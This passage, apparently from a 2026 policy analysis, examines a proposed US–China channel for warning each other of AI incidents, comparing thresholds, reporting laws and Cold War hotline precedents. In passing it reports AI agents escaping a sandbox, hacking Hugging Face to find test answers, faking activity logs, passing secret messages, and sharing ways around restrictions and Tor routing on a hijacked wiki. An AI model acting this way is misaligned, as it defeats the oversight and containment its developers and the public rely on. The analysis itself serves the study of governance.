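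American politicians described the threshold differently. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. Rubio's description, as quoted by Phoenix, was much wider, including events that could affect the economy or society and events that might lead to conflict between countries. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a hotline for serious incidents that threatened the security of *either* country (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026)).

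Cantwell's "either" would matter in the port example. The break-in might pose no threat to American security, so a rule limited to such threats would let Washington stay silent, even though the channel is meant for cases like this. Huxiu also asked who would decide, and whether the governments would judge separately or together. It thought Beijing would resist a definition written by one side, because that side could then invoke it whenever it wanted. The two governments had no common threshold at the end of October.

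The length of a deadline matters because earlier warnings are less accurate. In the first hour, Washington might know only that the agent came from an American company, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and that engineers were trying to stop it. A proper explanation takes much longer. OpenAI's report on the July breakout that reached Hugging Face ran to 37 pages, according to Huxiu. Governments should probably send a very short first message within hours and fuller accounts later, but both must accept that the first message may be wrong. Yuyuan Tantian wanted a time limit, and Bessent later spoke of "swiftly" notifying the other side. Neither government had publicly proposed a number of hours.

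The message also has to be useful. Chinese engineers would want to know which system had entered the port's network, what it was trying to do, and how to block it. American officials would worry that the answers would reveal how the model worked or where its safeguards had failed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested avoiding this argument at first through "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and build from there instead of negotiating detailed disclosure rules. This would be much easier to agree on, and it might get officials used to talking to each other. But it would not help much with the port, because hardly any information would be public in the first few hours. Neither government had said which details a warning must include.

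The Cold War precedent, the hotline of 1963, mainly solved the problem of slow delivery. Before it, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages by telegraph runner, and its ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, as Lawfare recounted in June 2024. Delivery is now instant, but someone still has to be awake, understand the message, and have the authority to act on it.

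It was unclear who in either capital would staff Bessent's emergency line. Economic officials had handled the September talks, with Bessent leading the American side. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the line, a spokesperson referred them to the competent authorities, while the commerce ministry confirmed only that a first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade talks. China's own list from the summit includes the emergency line, so Huxiu went too far in concluding from these replies that Beijing had accepted the dialogue but not the line. But no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for it, and in mid-November EconoTimes still found no public information about who would staff it.

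A warning should also change what the receiving government does. In the example, Beijing might disconnect the port's network, ask questions, and hold off on retaliation while the American company tried to shut the agent down. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lacked a common understanding of how to respond. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to keep records of past incidents, because without them neither could learn how such risks develop. The governments had published no procedure for the hours after an alert or for a later review.

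Finally, one side may say nothing about an incident because its government doesn't know about it, judged it too minor, or is hiding it, and outsiders can't tell which. Huxiu contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where satellites and inspectors can count warheads. AI companies keep their code secret, no outside body can audit them for both governments, and there is no list of incidents that both accept.

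Huxiu is right about incidents that stay inside one country. A cross-border intrusion is easier to catch because the victim may find traces of it, and Washington's silence about the port would then look very suspicious. Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for failing to notify but did not specify any. A duty to answer the other side's questions within a fixed time would probably be easier to negotiate than a penalty, and it would make silence harder to excuse. Neither government had publicly committed to either.

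### What would count as a substantive agreement

A substantive agreement on the channel would not need to settle every one of these steps. This is how it would differ from a promise to keep talking:

| | A promise to keep talking | A substantive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Separate accounts that differ on the commitments | One text, or matching texts, with the same commitments |
| Duty | To exchange views, or to set up a channel at some point | To warn the other side of incidents above a written threshold |
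| Time | A month for the next meeting | A deadline for the first warning and a date when the channel opens |
| Responsibility | "The two sides" | A specific office in each capital |

The test leaves out penalties, inspections, export controls and any limit on how powerful AI models may become, so it requires much less than some people feared from the talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May by R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supported crisis channels but warned against enforceable limits on AI, arguing that other countries could use them to overtake the United States. A duty to warn about a serious incident would not slow any company's research.

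Some results could fall between the two columns. An office in each capital but no threshold, for example, would be real progress but would still fall short, because either government could ignore an incident without breaking its word. The governments might also keep some details secret, such as contact numbers or the exact wording of the threshold. They would at least have to confirm that agreed rules existed and were in force. Otherwise, nobody outside could tell a confidential agreement from an unfinished one.

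Even fairly hopeful experts were aiming lower than this. Sheehan wanted the November round to turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and to create a way to communicate about fast-moving, cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. Neither goal required either government to accept a duty to send a warning.

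## October 2026: who doubted a real agreement, and why

Forecasters voiced their firmest doubts about an AI deal between Trump and Xi in September, before the Washington summit. By October the two governments had promised an incident channel, and the doubts had narrowed mostly to how much the November talks could add to that promise. They still rested on the same beliefs that competitors will not restrain themselves and that neither government trusts the other.

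### Who forecast what, and when

On 18 September, NPR forecast that the leaders had only a "dim" chance of changing the dynamic on AI. Four days later, Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon (2026) presented the doubts of Seth Center, the former Geneva negotiator, in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. Both reports were about the Washington summit, so neither is a prediction about Shenzhen.

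The documented reports by the South Korean news agency Newspim also date from September. On the 22nd, Newspim's *트럼프-시진핑 회담의 진짜 승부처는 'AI'* (2026) called AI the real deciding issue of the Washington summit and a test of "competition or coexistence", which left the outcome open. Three days later, Kwon Ji-eon (2026), in *트럼프·시진핑, AI 경쟁 전면화*, contrasted "freedom to develop" with "human control". This contrast points to the argument that different approaches to regulation would prevent a deal, an argument that depends on what each country's rules require.

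On 26 September Yonhap, another South Korean news agency, reported that American experts thought the summit had extended a "fragile truce" but could not restrain the instinct to compete over AI. They thought the real test would be whether the two governments carried out what they had agreed. Of the Korean reports, this one came closest to a forecast.

The most useful assessments in October came from the Brookings event on the 6th, which China Daily reported on the 9th. The speakers focused more on the November round of the AI dialogue, where officials would meet, than on the summit. The two were closely linked, since the leaders could hardly announce rules their officials had not drafted.

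James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was the most sceptical. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks.

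Lewis's answer was very firm, but it was about arms control, which usually means limiting what each side may build or deploy, often with some way of checking. A duty to warn the other side about an accident sets no such limits. His objection about data also applies much less to a warning than to a cap on the power of models, though his point about different perceptions of risk matters for both.

Matt Sheehan did not predict failure, but he thought the best near-term outcome might be something "short of cooperation", though better than unbridled competition. Kyle Chan was more hopeful and considered both of Sheehan's goals for November feasible.

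| Who and when | Meeting | What they thought unlikely | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts interviewed by NPR, 18 September | Washington summit | A change in the cycle of competition and mistrust | Chances "dim" |
| American experts quoted by Yonhap, 26 September | The period after the Washington summit | Restraint in the competition over AI | Firmly |
| Lewis, 6 October | No particular meeting | Treating AI as an arms-control problem at this stage | A plain "no" |
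| Sheehan, 6 October | November round of the AI dialogue | Full cooperation in the near term | Moderately |
| Chan, 6 October | November round of the AI dialogue | Quick agreement on detailed disclosure rules | Mildly, and hopeful about smaller steps |

In October, people mainly doubted whether the two governments could do more than talk. None of these three speakers said that Shenzhen would produce nothing on AI, and the unnamed sources in the report that The Star carried on 23 October gave no odds.

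### Why a competitor may refuse limits

Yonhap described Trump's position as a prisoner's dilemma in a 14 September report on his dislike of calls for a slowdown. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if they both had.

Suppose each government can either cap the power of its companies' AI models or let development continue. If China accepts a cap, the United States can extend its lead by continuing. If China continues, the United States has to do the same or fall behind. Chinese officials can reason in the same way, so both countries continue, even if both would prefer that both stopped. A promise alone does not solve this, because each side still gains by breaking it.

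This reasoning assumes that losing the race is the worst thing that can happen to either country. In CBS News's *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said the two countries' race for supremacy risked driving humanity "off a cliff". A government that believed this would have a reason to slow down even if its rival did not. Trump did not see it that way, writing in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a post quoted by Dylan Welch in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

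China has little reason to accept a cap now if its companies expect to catch up with American companies soon. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October, after DeepSeek's September release of V4.1 Flash, that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. An American official could conclude from the same figures that the United States cannot spare even a few months.

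But a narrow gap may also make limits easier to accept, since a cap would no longer freeze one country far behind the other. The three per cent gap on benchmarks is a rough measure, and it does not show how far apart the models are in cyberattacks or military use, where a small lead might matter most.

The two countries are pursuing somewhat different goals in AI. Newspim reported on 28 September that experts saw the United States using its capital and computing power to push the best models further, while China concentrated on efficiency and on spreading AI widely. In Washington on 6 October, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese developers could influence the global market without matching American companies at every point on the frontier.

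A limit that is fair to both countries is hard to design. A cap on computing power would probably hurt American companies most, because they have the most of it. A ban on releasing powerful open models would hurt Chinese companies more, since many of them find users abroad through open models. Each government could reasonably suspect that the safety rule the other favoured would also help the other's industry.

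Imran Khalid explains why Beijing might refuse even a limit that looked equal on paper. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), published on 14 September, he cites a June report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers embedded at the agency. He writes that asking China to give up capabilities that the United States is putting into service is "a wish", not a negotiating position.

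Khalid also thinks that Washington has less to offer in return than it believes. In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared exports of Nvidia's H200 chips in exchange for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Beijing then told its customs agents not to let the chips in and Chinese companies to hold their orders. Khalid concludes that China will spend real money on technological self-sufficiency and will not trade it away. The episode is good evidence against a bargain in which Washington relaxes chip controls and Beijing accepts limits on its models, but it has little bearing on an incident channel, because nobody had proposed offering chips in exchange for one.

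### Whether competition also rules out warnings

A government may want to send a warning for purely selfish reasons, whereas a cap on models is attractive only if the other side also accepts one. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese port, Washington benefits from explaining quickly, because the explanation makes retaliation less likely. It benefits even if Beijing never sends a warning of its own.

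Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, made roughly this distinction the day after Bessent proposed the alerts. He thought both countries could easily set up the mechanism, but that "little will change" in the competition itself (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Harjani meant the lack of change as a limitation, but it is also why two competitors could accept the mechanism.

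Competition can still discourage warnings. The selfish reason to warn is strong when the victim is likely to notice the intrusion, trace it and misread it, but much weaker when the incident might pass unnoticed. A company about to release a new model also has good commercial reasons to keep quiet about an escape, and its government may not want to help a foreign rival by publicising one.

Deliberate hacking creates a more awkward problem, because both governments run cyber operations against each other and prefer not to discuss them. If Washington reliably told Beijing which intrusions were accidents, Beijing might treat every unexplained intrusion as deliberate. Officials who want to keep their own operations deniable might therefore prefer a vague channel that they can use when it suits them. This is the best argument that competition would weaken a duty to warn, though these concerns wouldn't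 stop the two governments from setting up a telephone line.

So competition was a convincing reason to expect no slowdown and no binding limits on models, but a rather weak reason to expect no agreement on warnings, unless the warnings covered intrusions so broadly that they interfered with espionage.

### The fear of a trap

Sarah Beran, the former White House official, told NPR that both sides feared AI "being used as a cudgel". Chinese suspicion of American talk of AI safety and Senator Blumenthal's worry about theft were both versions of this fear. A government can doubt the other's motives for proposing an exchange of warnings and still want one.

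The dispute over distillation added to both worries. The six Chinese firms that American agencies accused on 8 September included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, according to Lim and Kok. Moonshot makes Kimi K3, one of the models that Welch lists as having acted outside the intended scope of a safety test. A Chinese warning about Kimi would have to start with information from a company that Washington was accusing of theft.

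Khalid doubts the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic restored global access to its model Fable 5 on 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days later. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought this left too little time to collect the data, train a model of that size and release it. His argument isn't conclusive, because "restored" implies that some people had access before July. But the American government had published no proof, so Chinese officials could easily see the accusation as a bargaining tool, as Khalid does.

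He feared that this grievance would set the tone of the September talks, but the two governments left it unsettled and endorsed the incident channel anyway. Mistrust about intellectual property therefore did not block an agreement about accidents, though that agreement required very little.

### Warnings as a source of weakness

Some suspicion of a warning system is justified even if both governments negotiate honestly. A warning is most useful before engineers have fixed the flaw that caused the incident, which is also when sharing it is most dangerous. If Washington tells Beijing how an agent got past its safeguards, Chinese intelligence could try the same method, and American intelligence could do the same with a warning from Beijing.

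The sender can reduce the risk by describing effects before causes. A first message could give the system's origin, the networks at risk and the steps that would block it, and a later one could explain the failure after it has been repaired. This fits Chan's "selective sharing" quite well. Some danger remains, since a skilled rival can learn where to look just from knowing that a particular model escaped.

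The two governments would at some point have to decide how much secrecy each would give up, and officials who distrust each other tend to give up very little.

### Checking whether the other side kept its word

Lewis's complaint about missing data matters most for verification, because the two governments had no agreed list of incidents to compare each other's reports against.

An incident can stay unknown to the public for months, even when it happens on a website anyone can visit in a country allied with the United States. In the spring of 2026, according to Khalid, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki and used it as a message board. They posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions and notes on routing traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The public learned of it only in early September.

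Checking has a more limited purpose in a duty to warn, though, than in arms control. The United States may lose something it cannot recover if China secretly exceeds a cap on the power of its models, but if China fails to report an incident, the United States only misses a warning it would not have received without the agreement. A government would be foolish to rely on the channel alone, but it can benefit from the channel without verifying every report.

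One important exception is a false warning. A government could use the channel to describe a deliberate attack as an accident and delay the response, so the receiving side should keep investigating and defending itself after a message arrives.

### The unanswered calls

Beijing's silence after the Belgrade bombing, the Hainan collision and the balloon incident is a more specific reason for pessimism. In the balloon case, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

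Of these cases, Belgrade is the closest to an AI accident. Washington maintained that the bombing was a mistake and wanted to explain, which is the situation Bessent proposed his alerts for. China was the injured party and did not take the call, even though an explanation might have been most useful then. An AI channel could fail in the same way if one country's agent escaped and the other country refused its call.

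A common explanation is that Chinese officials avoid speaking to a foreign government in a crisis until their leaders have decided on a position. An official who answers a call early may appear to have accepted the other side's version of events. Chinese officers have also objected that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Beijing may prefer to keep the risk high so that American forces stay further away.

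The second explanation applies less to AI. Governments choose to send reconnaissance planes, but nobody chooses to have an agent escape, so Beijing would gain little by making accidents more dangerous. The first explanation applies fully, because an incident at a Chinese port would be embarrassing, potentially political and very unclear in its first hours, and a junior official would have good reason to wait for instructions.

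A written message would partly solve this. The Moscow–Washington hotline carried text, which an official can read without having to answer at once. Beijing would at least know what Washington was claiming. Requiring officials to acknowledge a message within a fixed time, without commenting on it, might be enough to begin with. Replies that require a political decision would still be slow.

Beijing has also closed working channels for political reasons. It cut off direct talks between the two militaries in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR that American officials first used Track Two talks to float ideas about the level and subjects of renewed contacts, then took them into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue at Woodside in 2023. Channels can be restored, but this one took more than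 a year, and the two governments would have only hours to respond to an AI incident.

Lim and Kok found it unclear how an alert system would improve on this patchy record, and Harjani asked whether the two governments would use such a system effectively. This seems the most serious of the doubts about the channel, but it mainly concerns what would happen after an agreement, since governments can sign clear rules and then ignore them.

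### What the United States and the Soviet Union managed

The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements about dangerous accidents in less than a year, while they were pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. Competition and mistrust therefore do not necessarily prevent such agreements.

The first was the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, of 30 September 1971. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation if it "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. They would send urgent messages mainly over the hotline, which both already staffed.

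This is very close to the kind of substantive agreement the AI negotiators needed. It contained a duty, a threshold, a time and a channel. It had no inspections, penalties or limits on the number of weapons. The Soviet Union was catching up quickly in long-range missiles at the time and the United States wanted to stay ahead, but the two countries still agreed on a duty to warn.

American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been following each other closely, staging mock attacks and sometimes colliding. The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. It also required the two navies to exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

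The Soviet government signed the agreement even though Nixon had announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours on 8 May, with Soviet merchant ships in port at Haiphong. The agreement is also relevant to deliberate hacking, because much of the dangerous behaviour at sea had been deliberate. It regulated how the two sides' ships behaved near each other but left surveillance legal. Khalid proposes a broadly similar agreement on AI, in which the US and China would settle which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an autonomous system acts without orders.

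These agreements are strong evidence against the general claim that rivals cannot accept a duty to warn. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the same argument about AI in Lim and Kok's report, saying that an alert mechanism "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgement that both are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group took nearly the opposite view in the report, saying that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust, but the events of 1971 and 1972 support Sun.

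They do not show that an AI agreement would be easy or that it would work, for several reasons.

- **Time.** The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, four years before the signing. The nuclear agreement came eight years after the hotline and out of arms talks that had been under way since 1969. The AI negotiators had less than eight weeks between the two summits.
- **Control.** The two governments owned the warheads and the warships. Private companies own most of the AI models, and Harjani pointed out that the private sector was missing from the alert proposal.
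- **Evidence.** When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it. An AI agent can hide its origin, and its victim may not know that anything has happened.
- **Negotiators.** The US Navy Secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement on incidents at sea, so the people responsible for the ships had accepted the rules. Economic officials had handled AI in September.

Under the nuclear agreement, each government also judged for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to report, a weakness that an AI agreement could easily repeat. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The outside world learned of the incident only in the 1990s. Moscow could have argued that it did not need to report the near miss because the risk had passed, but both sides could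 have learned from it.

Beijing might behave differently from Moscow. Soviet leaders agreed to the hotline in 1963, a year after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. China's record with its own hotlines is much less encouraging. The Soviet cases are the better guide to whether rivals can agree on a text, but the unanswered calls should probably count for more in judging whether Beijing would answer a message.

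China has, however, accepted a formal duty to warn about another dangerous technology. The Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and within five months governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both China and the United States later joined. It requires a government to warn others when a radioactive release crosses a border and could affect safety in another country. This threshold is based on harm to the neighbour, much like the one Senator Cantwell wanted for AI. The convention's quick adoption after Chernobyl also supports the suspicion of Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan scholar, that it might take an accident to produce concrete steps.

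### The replies to the doubters

The hopeful side did not claim that competition or mistrust would go away. At Brookings, Sheehan argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding either side to reciprocal restraints. If engineers in either country learn a better way to detect when a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, they can use it whatever the other country does. This is a good answer to the prisoner's dilemma, provided the method does not also make the models more capable.

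Chan said even a thin dialogue is valuable because official talks provide a "green light from the top" in China, which lets people lower down engage. The usual explanation for the unanswered calls is that Chinese officials lack permission to respond. If so, standing permission to talk about AI incidents would be worth having even before anybody has agreed on a threshold. But being allowed to attend a meeting in November does not mean officials can answer an alert in the middle of the night.

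In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise wanted the United States and China to acquire "a habit of talking". Sheehan's first goal for November, a structured and continuing dialogue, would serve that purpose. Experience between the United States and the Soviet Union supports their view, since the annual naval meetings gave officers a routine way to raise complaints even when relations were bad.

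Chinese state media were at least as positive. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) appeared on the day the Washington summit opened. After the summit, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) judged the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier. It said both governments were willing and the remaining question was how to proceed. This optimism is partly a message that Beijing wanted to send, but it is still informative because Chinese officials had used the 2024 talks to complain about American restrictions.

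Bessent was confident on 3 October that Beijing would agree to a notification process. His view deserves some weight because he had led the talks for the American side and knew what the Chinese had told him. But he also had an obvious interest in sounding confident, and he did not say whether the process would require either government to send a warning.

Much of the apparent disagreement came from people judging different things. Lewis thought arms control was unsuitable and Chan thought a way to communicate was feasible, and they could both be right. Welch expressed both doubt and some hope before the Washington summit, when he wrote in his German Marshall Fund article that expectations should be low but that this "should not mean no expectations".

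The main disagreement was over whether the two governments would accept a duty to warn, and whether they would honour it. The US–Soviet agreements suggested that accepting one was quite possible in principle, even with little trust and continued competition. But those agreements had taken years to negotiate, and the negotiators had started with a clearer idea of what counted as a nuclear accident or a collision than anyone had of an AI incident. With a few weeks left, lack of time was a better reason than competition or mistrust to doubt that Shenzhen would produce a substantive agreement.

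## How American and Chinese AI rules differ, and whether that stood in the way

The remaining reason for doubt was that the two countries regulate AI differently. Newspim had summed up the difference as "freedom to develop" against "human control", which is a fair summary of what Trump and Xi said in September but fits their countries' rules less well. Some American companies must legally report AI incidents, and much of China's regulation covers the content of chatbots' public answers, which has little to do with keeping control of a powerful model.

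### What Trump wanted to leave alone

On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the time, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that month. Proposals in Congress, such as Representative Ro Khanna's for an AI safety institute with regulatory powers, had not become law.

The post was consistent with his other remarks that month. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026) and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that his government would watch AI "through the Department of Justice" (Rozen and Slattery, *Trump says US Justice Department could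 rein in AI companies if needed*, 2026). He also rejected "globalist" control of the technology (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors mostly act after a crime, so they are a poor source of early warnings about accidents, and a company that fears prosecution may disclose less.

Trump had already accepted some oversight, though. On 2 June he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*. The White House then drew up a framework for vetting models and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework,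 so only a select group of companies would know the details.

The arrangements also changed within days of his post. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted Trump as calling the accord "morally binding". Its text left open whether these steps could later become law.

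On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This could have helped the incident channel, because Bessent had led the talks with China and would now serve with the officials who followed AI at home. But the accord's auditors report to each company's board, and the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe include no duty to tell the government about an escaped agent.

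### California's duty to report

The most important binding rule on AI incidents in the United States was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of qualifying incident:

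- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
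- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a plain description, and say whether the company was using the model internally.

The breakout of OpenAI's models in the summer tested these definitions. The company had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability, and had confined them to a sandbox. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*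 reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explained that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only deception that an evaluation was meant to elicit, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill.

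Arnold and Llerena (2026) give a better explanation in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the hardest part would be showing increased catastrophic risk, since the hack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. In July they also doubted that the agents had clearly deceived OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which seems to weaken the doubt about deception but leaves the question about catastrophic risk open.

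California officials read SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report the hack, but the company told law enforcement and other authorities anyway, according to a company spokesperson. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack, blaming it on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

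Other states' laws do not fill the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Even a reportable incident might reach Washington late or not at all, because California "may" pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, and must first weigh risks to trade secrets and national security.

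### China's rules on AI and on cyber incidents

China had many more binding rules than the United States. Its authorities had written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to an official cited in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

The main rules for chatbots and similar services date from 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. The filing is formally due within ten working days of launch, but in practice large models go through a separate registration before the public can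 use them.

Much of this process checks whether a model produces forbidden content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and promptly report it to the authorities. The measures apply only to models offered to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test, even if it did a lot of damage.

Separate labelling rules from the CAC and three other bodies took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must attach hidden labels to AI-generated files, and visible ones where the public might otherwise be misled. The labels may help people spot a fake video but would not help officials trace an intrusion. Mills describes Chinese regulation as centred on content control and data governance, and both sets of rules fit that description well.

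The rules most relevant to the incident channel were general cybersecurity rules. Since 1 November 2025 the CAC has required anyone who owns or runs a network in China, or provides services through one, to report serious cybersecurity incidents, including intrusions by AI agents as well as human hackers. According to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to inform the responsible regulator and the police, bodies under the central government have two hours, and everyone else has four hours to inform the provincial internet regulator. Reports of the most serious incidents must then reach the national level within another 30 to 60 minutes. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) describes the requirements as among the world's strictest.

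The CAC balances speed and accuracy sensibly. An operator that does not yet know the cause can first report the systems affected, the time, the impact and its response. It then has 24 hours to add the rest, including its preliminary analysis and any leads on the attacker. A full review is due within 30 days after the incident ends. Operators that report late, leave things out or lie face penalties, which are heavier if serious harm results.

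A severity guide determines which incidents are serious enough. The December 2023 draft, *网络安全事件分级指南*, put an incident in the top grade if it caused direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million), exposed the personal data of more than 100 million people, or shut down critical infrastructure completely for six hours. The CAC may have changed these figures in the final version, but the draft shows how its officials were thinking about severity.

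### One escape under both systems

Suppose an AI company is testing unreleased agents, and they escape through a flaw in their sandbox. They break into a foreign freight company's network, copy customer files and stop the company from taking bookings for a day. Nobody is hurt, but the freight company loses 120 million yuan, or roughly $17 million.

On the draft Chinese scale this incident is in the top grade. Under SB 53 the loss is less than a fiftieth of what would count as catastrophic damage. The duties to report depend on which country the agents came from:

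| | What the AI company must do | What the freight company must do |
|---|---|---|
| American agents break into a Chinese company | Probably nothing under SB 53, unless the agents deceived their developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Tell the provincial regulator within four hours, which tells the national regulator within one more |
| Chinese agents break into an American company | Nothing clearly, unless its own network also suffered serious harm | It varies. Under a 2022 federal law, operators of critical infrastructure have 72 hours once the detailed rules apply |

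If the agents were American, Beijing would learn of the break-in within about five hours of the freight company noticing it. But the report would mostly describe the damage in China and probably would not reveal that the intruder had escaped from a test in California. Only the AI company would know that, and it might not have to tell anyone. Beijing would therefore learn of the attack first, and Washington, which ought to explain it, might know nothing about it.

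A worse incident might not solve this. If the escape caused a death, the American company would have to report it but might have up to 15 days, while the Chinese company's deadline would pass on the first day. Once the American company reported, California could decide whether to tell Washington.

Beijing could still use the channel to ask whether the agents were American. Federal officials could call the few companies that run agents this capable and would probably get an answer, since OpenAI talked to the authorities voluntarily. The channel would be useful for this only if Beijing asked before retaliating.

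If the agents are Chinese, there is still a gap, though a less obvious one. China's reporting duty falls mainly on the operator of the damaged network. The rules define an incident partly by its effect on "the country, society, and economy", which presumably means China's, so losses at an American freight company might not count. A separate clause requires operators to report possible crimes to the police immediately. That might cover the break-in, although the developer could argue that an accident is not a crime.

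Beijing might have to learn of the incident from the Americans. Once it knew, though, it could probably get an explanation from the developer faster than Washington could from an American company, because the CAC has great power over which services a company may offer.

So neither government could count on learning enough about an agent from one of its own AI companies to warn the other. Each would learn more from victims in its own country, which would help it defend its own networks but not warn the other side.

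### Common standards and incident warnings

The argument about regulation mixes the claim that the two countries' rules prevent common safety standards with the separate claim that those rules prevent an incident channel.

The argument about standards is fairly strong if the standards are meant to be binding. Trump would have had to accept the kind of obligation from Beijing that he had rejected at home. The American vetting framework was also secret, so Chinese officials could not easily compare it with their own assessment. And the constitution's protection of free speech would almost certainly prevent any American government from adopting a test for politically forbidden content.

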